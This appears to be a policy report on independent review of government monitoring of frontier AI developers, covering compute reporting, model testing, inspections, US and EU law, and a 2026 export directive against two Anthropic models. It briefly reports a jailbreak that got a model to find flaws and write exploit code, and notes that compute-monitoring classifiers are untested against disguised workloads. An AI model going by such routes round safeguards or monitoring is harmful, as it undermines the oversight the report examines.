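# Independent Review of Government Monitoring of AI Systems and Frontier Developers

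## What is being monitored, and what independent review means

In an independent review of AI monitoring, a court, commissioner or board examines how a government collects information about AI systems, the companies that build them and the people who use them. These companies are frontier developers, the few firms (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that train the most capable general-purpose models. The reviewer is independent of the monitoring agency, the government body that collects the information, and either approves the monitoring in advance or examines it afterward.

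Governments want this information because developers hold most of it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how states could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that if governments cannot see what developers are doing, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, argues that a government may lock in bad policy if it acts too early and may leave people exposed if it waits. It recommends gathering evidence first, trusting companies to report on their own practices while government bodies keep the power to verify the claims.

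A government agency that tests a model is checking the developer, while independent review checks the agency. People confuse these two layers of checking. In December 2026, six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies will pay these auditors to examine model safety, not whether a government agency collected too much data or misread it.

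### Four kinds of monitoring

What a government learns, and at whose expense, depends on what it gets to see.

With **company reports**, the government sees what the developer writes down, such as a large training run, a safety incident, or a cluster of chips above a certain size. The trigger for reporting has often been computing power. In 2023, US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report any system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, 2025). The next administration revoked it in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants firms to also disclose how they use AI to build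 new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

The weakness of reports is that the developer writes them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK had no independent technical means of checking the computing figures companies supplied.

Reports from AI developers mostly contain the developer's own secrets, though they can also include information about users, for instance if an incident report reproduces someone's conversation with a model. Reports from cloud providers, which rent out chips, expose customers much more. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses proposals for cloud providers to tell regulators how much computing power each developer used, and to report customers who match a government-defined "high-risk" profile.

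**Access to models for testing** lets the government run the system itself. Testers write their own prompts and study the answers to learn whether the model can, for example, find and exploit software flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute does this before release by agreement with developers, and *Executive Order 14409* (2026), in the *Federal Register*, calls for a voluntary American version. The secrets at stake are the developer's unreleased product and possibly its weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. O'Gara and colleagues think future hardware could let outside auditors run sophisticated evaluations without direct access to the weights. Because the testers write the prompts, the testing requires no user data.

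In an **inspection**, officials enter a site, or demand records or code, to check for themselves. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list periodic visits to data centres to verify chip inventories, wider inspections of safety and security practices, and audit teams that sit inside the company, like compliance monitors in finance. They see no technological hurdle to the chip-counting visits, but think the other two need significant work. They want a capacity to halt AI development, which is far more than most monitoring proposals seek. Inspecting a server hall exposes trade secrets, and inspecting a developer's databases can also expose information about its users, so a reviewer has to ask which records the inspectors may open.

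**Continuous feeds** send data to the government for as long as the connection stays open, without visits or filings. The cruder versions monitor buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes joint monitoring of the portals through which chips enter and leave a data centre, with the START nuclear arms treaty as precedent. It also proposes cameras inside the data centre that focus on the chips. Resident auditors and permanent cameras fall between inspections and continuous feeds.

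More detailed monitoring tracks the computing itself. Cloud providers already log chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for billing. Ansari reports that classifiers using such signals have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. That result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against a customer who disguises the work. Meters built into the chips would be harder to fool, but they would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and a further four years to spread widely. A reviewer in 2026 would therefore be assessing monitoring based on billing records and power readings, with on-chip measurements still years away.

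Feeds differ greatly in whom they affect. A chip's location mainly concerns its owner. Workload data can reveal what a cloud provider's customer is doing, a problem that *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses as "tenant" privacy. Usage logs, which record what people typed into a model and what it returned, affect users most. They also show how well the developer's product sells, which the developer would rather keep from competitors. O'Gara and colleagues, who favour hardware monitoring, concede that a careless design could let governments increase surveillance of citizens and suppress legitimate activity.

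American law gives users some protection here, though how much is uncertain. Under the third-party doctrine, people who give information to a company generally lose constitutional protection against the government obtaining it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court declined, by five votes to four, to extend that doctrine to a phone company's record of a man's movements. The record held 12,898 location points over 127 days (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Months of someone's conversations with a chatbot could easily reveal more than that, but the Court did not decide whether the doctrine applies to them.

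### Four choices in designing a review

Review can be both judicial, meaning that a judge decides, and ex parte, meaning that the judge hears only one side. In monitoring cases, that side is the government. Judges review ordinary search warrant applications this way.

Anyone designing a review has four choices to make, and an answer to one does not fix the others.

The reviewer may be a judge, a commissioner, a board, or a minister whose decision a judge must confirm. Most importantly, the reviewer should be independent, which means that the monitoring agency cannot pick, instruct or remove the reviewer, or control what the reviewer sees. Offices inside an agency struggle to meet that test. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* argues that internal civil liberties offices are too often captured by the agency or sidelined by its leadership. It was written during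 the Biden administration about the government's own use of AI.

A body's formal status does not settle whether it is independent either. CAISSI, the US centre that tests AI models, is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) cites two anonymous former officials who said that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence the centre's findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money. CAISSI tests models and is not a reviewer in the sense used above, but a reviewer would be open to the same kind of pressure.

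Forms of review differ in whom the decision-maker hears. In an ex parte application, only the agency presents its case. In a full hearing, the company or person affected can answer the agency. Between these, a court can appoint an outside lawyer or expert to advise it (an amicus), or a security-cleared advocate can represent someone who is excluded from the hearing.

An approval can cover a case or a programme. A case approval names a target. A programme approval permits a whole system of collection and sets its rules, but lets the agency choose targets within them. Lawyers have long been uneasy about leaving that choice to the agency. In 1765 Lord Mansfield, an English judge, held that warrants letting an officer decide which unnamed people to arrest for seditious libel were unlawful, because the magistrate should judge and then direct the officer. The difference between the two kinds of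 approval is one of degree, though, since monitoring under a case approval can also affect many people. The average wiretap that American judges authorised in 1970 caught 44 people and 655 conversations.

Independent review can happen before the monitoring starts, while it runs, or after it ends, and a review system can combine all three.

Three familiar procedures differ on these choices. Under Section 702, a US law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court sits in secret and approves yearly programmes for collecting foreigners' communications from American providers.

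| | Who decides | Whom they hear | What the approval covers | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal search warrant | A magistrate or judge | The police | One place and the items sought there | Before the search, with a possible challenge at trial |
| Yearly Section 702 approval | A judge of the surveillance court | Normally the government alone | A programme | Before each year's collection, with compliance checks during it |
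| Contested regulatory hearing | A judge or another neutral official | The agency and the company | One demand for records or entry | Before the company must comply |

The challenge at trial in the top row is an important safeguard. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), two detectives had sworn that they spoke personally with two people at a suspect's workplace about the clothes he usually wore. His lawyer wanted to call witnesses to show that these conversations never took place, but the Delaware courts refused. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a defendant who makes a substantial preliminary showing that the police lied, or were reckless about the truth, can have a hearing if the warrant would fail without the false statement.

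The Court's reasons concerned the one-sided procedure, not the quality of magistrates. Police apply for a warrant ex parte because a suspect with notice could destroy the evidence. But an inquiry with one side present is "likely to be less vigorous", the magistrate does not know the facts that would contradict the police, and everybody is in a hurry. A later hearing partly makes up for this, but it depends on a trial at which the defendant learns what the police swore to. Most people whose data a monitoring programme collects will never have such a trial, so a reviewer who borrows the ex parte application from criminal procedure does not automatically get the later hearing as well.

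### The case for independent review

The classic American statement of the need for independent review is the Supreme Court's 1972 decision in *United States v. United States District Court*, usually called the Keith case. The Attorney General had approved wiretaps, without a warrant, on people the government suspected of plotting against it. The Court held that the government needs a judge's approval before it conducts surveillance of domestic organisations on security grounds.

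The Court reasoned that people with a duty to investigate should not be the "sole judges" of when to use intrusive means, because they are under pressure to find evidence and may overlook privacy and speech. It did not claim that the officials were dishonest, and it allowed that this particular wiretap may well have been reasonable. The Court gave speech heavy weight because governments tend to suspect their fiercest critics, and "domestic security" is vague enough to cover them. The government offered limited court review after the surveillance, but the Court answered that such review would never reach surveillance that did not lead to prosecution.

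Critics of AI monitoring make a similar complaint about power over firms. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" because of their cyber capabilities. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that the agency uses a "classified benchmark you can't see or contest", as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. He granted that a developer can still decline to hand over access, which is the next step. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* also objects to the secret benchmark. The worry about speech applies more to usage logs, which could show an agency who has been asking a model about a protest or a leaked document.

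Monitors can also make honest mistakes. A benchmark may measure the wrong thing, or an analyst may mistake a harmless workload for a forbidden training run, and if the evidence is classified, no outsider can point out the error. Just Security cites the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US body created to review counterterrorism programmes, as an example of what a reviewer with access can do. The board examined the bulk collection of Americans' call records, used information held by the agencies to assess whether the programme worked, and told the public how it operated.

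### The case against, or for less of it

Much of the case against independent review appears in the government's briefs in Keith. The government argued that judges have "neither the knowledge nor the techniques" to tell whether surveillance is necessary for national security, which depends on many complex and subtle factors. Its other main argument was that every application adds a judge, a clerk, a stenographer and perhaps a bailiff to the people who know about the surveillance, and a leak can get an informant killed. A 1972 U.S. Senate hearing record contains a similar argument that court approval leads to the disclosure of sources and cripples counter-espionage, while law-abiding citizens have nothing to fear.

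In Keith, the U.S. Supreme Court conceded that the government's position had "pragmatic force" but still refused a complete exemption. It also called the question before it narrow and did not rule on surveillance of foreign powers. The case is therefore good evidence about the arguments but much weaker authority on what the law requires when an agency asks a company for a training report.

Few judges could say what a score on a hacking benchmark implies, so judges who review AI monitoring should have technical help. Their lack of expertise may seem a stronger objection to review than it was for wiretaps, but specialists also have trouble interpreting these scores. *The Closing Window*, which argues for more monitoring, acknowledges that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that it is hard to infer a level of risk from a test result. If the agency's own inferences are that uncertain,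 someone outside the agency should check them.

Speed is a harder problem. Under Executive Order 14409, the government could have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. A three-week review would use up most of that time. Supporters of quick action can reasonably ask for a testing programme to be approved in advance, or for emergency powers with review immediately afterwards.

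The remaining objection, often raised by people who distrust surveillance, is that weak review may be worse than none because it gives a programme unearned respectability. The oversight board that Just Security praises had 25 staff at the end of 2023, one of them identified as a technologist, to cover all of US counterterrorism. For years it had often lacked enough members to operate. A reviewer with so few people, hearing only from the agency, could in good faith approve everything it was shown. This seems the most serious of the objections, but it bears more on how to design a review than on whether to have one.

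### How this differs from spying

The usual reason for hearing only the government's side, as with a wiretap, is that notifying the target would ruin the operation. That reason often doesn't apply to frontier developers, who usually know the government is watching because they file the reports, host the testers and install the equipment. An agency that wants a training report loses little by letting the company argue against the demand first.

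There are exceptions. A surprise inspection works only if its target doesn't know about it in advance. Infrared imaging can find a data centre without its owner's help, and Barnett and colleagues list espionage among the ways to monitor AI development. In those cases, an ex parte application makes sense for the same reason it does for the police.

Unlike the developer, users usually don't know when an agency has received a log of their conversations or a cloud provider's record of their computing. The developer can object on their behalf, and sometimes will, because it has a commercial interest in keeping their trust. But it may care more about protecting its trade secrets or staying on good terms with the government. In that case, nobody represents the users at a hearing, even if both the agency and the developer attend.

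## How governments monitor frontier developers now, and who checks them

As of late 2026, the US federal government relies mainly on developers agreeing to show it their models, and some states require written reports. The European Union can demand documents and access, and can fine companies that refuse. None of these systems requires a judge's approval before monitoring starts, so independent review depends largely on what a company can contest and how soon.

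| | What the government gets | Legal power | Who approves | Outside review | What a company can contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Access to models before release | None to compel; developers agree | Executive officials | None in the order | Nothing under the order itself |
| EU AI Act | Documents, model access, source code | A statute, with fines | The European Commission | EU courts, afterwards | Commission decisions and fines |
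| California Senate Bill 53 | Safety frameworks, incident reports, risk summaries | A statute, with fines | Nobody case by case; the statute sets the duty | State courts, if the attorney general sues | The alleged violation and the penalty |

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to produce a benchmark and a framework.

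The benchmark is a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities. A model above the threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold after consulting other executive branch officials. The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model still in development would be covered, give the government the early access described above for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model next.

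The order's conditions on this access cover confidentiality, intellectual property and the risk of leaks by insiders. It does not include a request for users' data. The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, wrote in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that companies that take part may still face probing questions about how they designed, trained and tested their models. It also warned that attackers could target the federal systems that hold these details.

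The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted the choice of the NSA, an intelligence agency, over a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A civilian body could more easily publish its test and let developers dispute it. Breaking Defense pointed out that under the order, officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored.

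The designation has few formal consequences. Section 3(c) says that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, and there is no penalty for refusing. Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no right enforceable in court against the United States. A developer that thinks the NSA misjudged its model therefore cannot sue under the order, though it keeps any rights it has under other laws. The order does not provide for a court, commissioner or board to review the benchmark.

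The Congressional Research Service saw a different weakness in the voluntary design. The government could miss the models it most needs to see if a major developer declines to take part or if the NSA defines the category narrowly.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework in early August 2026 and declined to publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests American models before their release.

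Conner argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. His main evidence, apart from the order to Anthropic described below, is OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, OpenAI said that it had previewed the model for the government and, at the government's request, was releasing it first to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to a licensing system, but he thinks the steps together do.

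The order's text supports the opposite view, since a developer may decline and has no further obligations if it does. OpenAI also described the limited launch as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. It may have wanted good relations with the government for reasons unrelated to any threat. Conner infers that the company was afraid but cites no statement from it that it was.

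Still, a company deciding whether to take part will consider everything the government can do to it, including under other laws. Section 3(c) states only that the order's own provisions on frontier models do not authorise licensing, and section 5(a) preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic in June, ten days after the president signed the order. Conner calls that action a stark contradiction of section 3(c), but the section is narrower than that criticism implies.

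### The directive to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted who could use two of Anthropic's models. This was not monitoring, since the department's letter did not demand data or access for testers. It still matters to the design of review because it shows that a technical finding no outsider has tested can lead to restrictions on a model's use.

Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon then reported a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that bypassed its safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

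The claim that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw its models comes from an Axios report, which Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026) relayed. An unnamed source told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m., told the company to withdraw the models and cited a national security threat without giving details. The source said "we" when describing the company's response, so presumably spoke from Anthropic's side. By the same account, Anthropic had finished testing Fable with the government before release and received approval to deploy it.

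The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., more than four hours after the reported call, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. According to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Commerce threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

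#### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. Commerce cited section 744.22 of the export regulations, which concerns the risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. It also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

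Both are a poor fit, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The regulation deals with particular countries, but the letter covered nearly every foreigner and did not identify a military intelligence use. It is also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer, without ever seeing the model's code or weights. The regulators wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release.

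The law firm Mayer Brown raised a similar doubt in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and the advice was still on its website. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked it.

The government can argue that access may eventually give away some of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on a large number of another model's answers, a technique called distillation. It can also argue that the answers themselves might count as technology under the export rules, which define the term broadly, if they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, made this second argument before the letter became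 public and thought the legal framework plausible on its face. However, the letter named the two models and did not mention particular outputs, which weakens the argument. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for seeing a risk, but called a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

#### The disputed evidence

The two sides described the same jailbreak very differently. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it could make a cyber weapon operable. According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only after the company refused.

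Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), acknowledged that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company then tried the same task on eight other models, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, and a Chinese developer's model, Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

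If that result is right, withdrawing Fable did little to hinder attackers, who could use another model. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, with a great deal of money at stake. An outside tester with the Amazon report and access to the same models could have repeated the comparison to check the result. This would have shown whether the available evidence supported the order, though officials might still reasonably have worried that the same trick would unlock something worse on a different task.

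#### Who checked the order

Nobody outside the Commerce Department had to approve the directive. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked the questions a reviewer would have asked, in a letter of 18 June published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They requested the technical evaluations behind the decision and the names of the bodies that prepared them. They asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested those models to the same standard, and whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem. They also asked who could restore access, and on what criteria. They wanted answers by 26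 June, two weeks after the shutdown, so even a prompt reply would have come too late to affect the decision.

Going to court is also hard. People who challenge a federal agency usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, but its judicial review provisions do not apply to decisions made under the Export Control Reform Act. Challengers must mostly argue that the Commerce Department violated the Constitution or went beyond its powers altogether. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The government withdrew the restrictions a week later. American courts often dismiss challenges to orders that are no longer in effect, so an agency can sometimes avoid a ruling by withdrawing its order.

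#### How it ended

On 26 June Commerce restored Mythos to a set of approved American organisations and let Anthropic's foreign employees use it. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Commerce dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. Access returned on 1 July. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable was in "alignment" with American interests.

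In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. By Anthropic's figures, the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also causes more refusals of harmless coding requests. Officials could still argue that their pressure had produced a needed repair, and Anthropic that it had patched a trivial problem to get its product back.

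The dispute also led to more monitoring. Anthropic promised government partners expanded early access to its models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, computing power for government tests, and prepublication copies of its reports on how people misuse its models. The last promise may matter to users, depending on how much those reports reveal about individuals. Separately, Anthropic had begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days for its own investigations of jailbreaks, so a month of conversations would now be in storage if an agency wanted to see them.

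### The federal testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body within the Commerce Department, could have tested the Amazon finding. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the centre seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the shutdown, and its head reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, but the tests seem to have had little effect on the decision. Neither the government nor the companies are legally required to act on the centre's findings.

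The public cannot easily read the centre's findings either. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that in June officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the executive order. Anthropic says that the centre's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but outsiders cannot verify this without a published assessment.

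The centre has also moved closer to the White House. In October the administration was planning to transfer three of the centre's senior officials there, to work under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with Commerce, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

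The Associated Press put the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer estimated in July that the British institute had almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. The American centre has had no permanent head since its last director resigned. He had held the job for a few months, and his predecessor for only days.

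The centre cannot independently review the executive order's programme, however skilled its staff, because it takes part in the testing that a reviewer would have to examine. Cairncross is also one of the officials whom the NSA's director consults before designating a model, and some of the centre's senior people would answer to him if the October plan went ahead.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts comparable powers into a statute. Companies that supply general-purpose models must keep technical documentation. Those that supply the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also test them and report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office and has had the power to do so since 2 August 2026.

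Under **Article 91**, the Commission can ask a company for that documentation and anything else it needs to judge whether the company is complying. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline, and mention the fines for wrong or misleading answers. The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before the request is sent.

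**Article 92** lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from a panel of independent scientists that the Act sets up. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can then require access to the model, including its source code, but must again give its reasons. It can also appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. The company does not choose these experts, but their mandate covers only the company's model and does not extend to checking the Commission.

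**Article 93** lets the Commission go beyond monitoring and ask a company to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This last power would cover a case like Fable's.

Article 94 gives companies the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, adapted as needed to the different setting. An authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how, and by when, it can appeal. It must also give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts, unless the matter is too urgent. In urgent cases, it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review what it did. A Fable order made on these terms could still have taken effect the same day, but the company would have received written grounds and a hearing soon after. It is less clear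 whether a simple request for documents counts as a measure that requires a hearing first.

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the company deliberately or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information or refuses access. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Companies normally have two months to ask the EU courts to annul other binding Commission decisions, which stay in force in the meantime unless a court suspends them.

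The system's main weakness for independent review is that the Commission opens the case, gathers the evidence and decides the outcome, and an independent judge reviews the case only if the company sues. A developer that wants to stay on good terms with its regulator may not sue. Much will also depend on the implementing rules the Act requires the Commission to adopt on how evaluations run, how it selects outside experts, and what safeguards apply before a fine.

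Users have fewer options than developers. The EU treaties generally let people challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if it concerns them directly and individually, and a person whose conversations turned up in an evidence file would struggle to show that. They could complain to the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent authority that oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, but only if they knew the Commission had their data.

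### American states

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours. Developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These reports are exempt from public records requests. If a company breaks the law, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, so the company can defend itself in court before it has to pay.

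New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has passed a law on similar subjects. Under these laws, the states rely mostly on what developers report. This is less intrusive than the EU's powers, but it gives the states few ways to discover that a report is wrong.

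### Auditors chosen by the companies

Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls to track what their models can do, internal teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The commitments are voluntary, but the law firm Arnold & Porter warned in *What’s In A Name?* (2026) that such promises can over time shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

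On 3 December the administration met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and announced dates. CNA reported that the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month, to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for the board committees to first meet by that same day. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways.

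The accord is not government monitoring as this report uses the term, because the published commitments do not require the companies to give the auditors' results to an agency. If the government began collecting the auditors' reports, the accord would become government monitoring, and someone would have to decide what the agency may ask for and what it may do with the answers.

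## Deciding which monitoring needs approval before it starts

For each kind of information an agency wants, a drafter has to decide whether the agency can start collecting it without outside approval. A judge who had to approve every routine report would have little time for more important collections, but without any prior approval, developers and users could only complain afterwards. More intrusive collection should therefore need stricter approval. How intrusive it is depends on whether the company agrees, whose information the agency gets, how long the collection runs, and how freely officials can choose what to look at.

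American courts have ruled on similar questions for sixty years, mostly in disputes over apartments, warehouses, hotels and fishing boats. Their rulings set a legal minimum for monitoring in the US, and a drafter can set stricter requirements.

### Warrants for inspectors

In 1959 the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless safety inspection of a home. It reversed its position in 1967 in *Camara v. Municipal Court*, holding that housing inspectors needed a warrant to enter the flat of a San Francisco tenant who had refused to let them in. Landmark Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm that campaigns for limited government, recounts the reversal in a brief.

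The Court also made this warrant easier to get. Police who want to search a house normally need probable cause to think that evidence of a crime is inside. To get what lawyers call an administrative warrant, a housing inspector has to show only that the visit follows reasonable standards, such as the time since the last inspection or the condition of buildings in the area. In *See v. City of Seattle*, decided the same day, the Court applied the rule to a locked commercial warehouse whose owner had turned away a fire inspector.

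*See* also lets an agency demand a company's records without a warrant if the demand is limited in scope, relevant and specific, and if the company can ask a court to review it before being penalized for refusing. Most demands for training reports or safety assessments would fall under this rule because officials don't enter the building.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a workplace safety inspector arrived at an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. The agency had received no complaint about the firm, which had come up in its selection process. The owner refused entry, and the Supreme Court agreed that the inspector needed a warrant. The agency could get one by showing that it had picked the firm under a general plan based on neutral criteria, and it could apply without notifying the firm if it needed surprise.

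A neutral plan would be valuable in AI monitoring because there are so few developers and officials know them all. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recalls that Pentagon officials were feuding publicly with Anthropic a few months before the Commerce Department's June directive. He thinks an objective observer could reasonably see personal animosity as a factor in the directive, though his own argument does not depend on it. An agency that chose which data centres to monitor by chip count, or at random, would be much harder to accuse of acting out of animosity.

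The most useful case for drafters is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and made refusal a crime. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement 5–4 because hoteliers had no chance of precompliance review, meaning a ruling from a neutral decision-maker before they could be punished for refusing.

This protection places little burden on an agency. Officials can write the demand themselves, and the neutral decision-maker, who may be an administrative judge, gets involved only if the company objects. If officers fear that a hotelier will alter the register in the meantime, they can guard it or apply for an ex parte warrant. For AI monitoring, the equivalent would be an order to preserve the records while someone decides whether the agency can read them.

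### The exception for closely regulated businesses

An agency can avoid most of these requirements if the business is in a "closely regulated" industry. The Supreme Court has put four industries in this category: alcohol, firearms, mining and junkyards. It reasons that people who enter such a business know inspectors will come and so expect less privacy.

The test comes from *New York v. Burger* (1987), in which police without a warrant searched a Brooklyn junkyard and found stolen vehicles. The Court set three conditions for such searches:

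- The government must have a substantial interest behind its regulation of the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make the regulation work.
- The rules must do the job of a warrant, by telling owners what inspectors can lawfully search and by limiting the inspectors' discretion.

Whether frontier AI falls into this category would decide a great deal, and no court has ruled on it.

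The argument that frontier AI is a closely regulated industry starts with danger. The Court stressed the risk of violent crime when it approved inspections of gun dealers, and the risk to miners when it approved inspections of mines. In *Patel* it distinguished hotels partly because nothing inherent in running one poses a clear and significant risk to the public. A government that designates models for their hacking abilities could say that AI is more like guns than hotels. It could also point to the growing number of state laws on safety frameworks and incident reports. Lower courts have also been generous to regulators. According to Reason's *Maine Lobsterman Asks the Supreme Court To Strike Down a Rule* (2026), the list of closely regulated trades now includes pharmacies, day care centres, commercial fisheries and jewellers.

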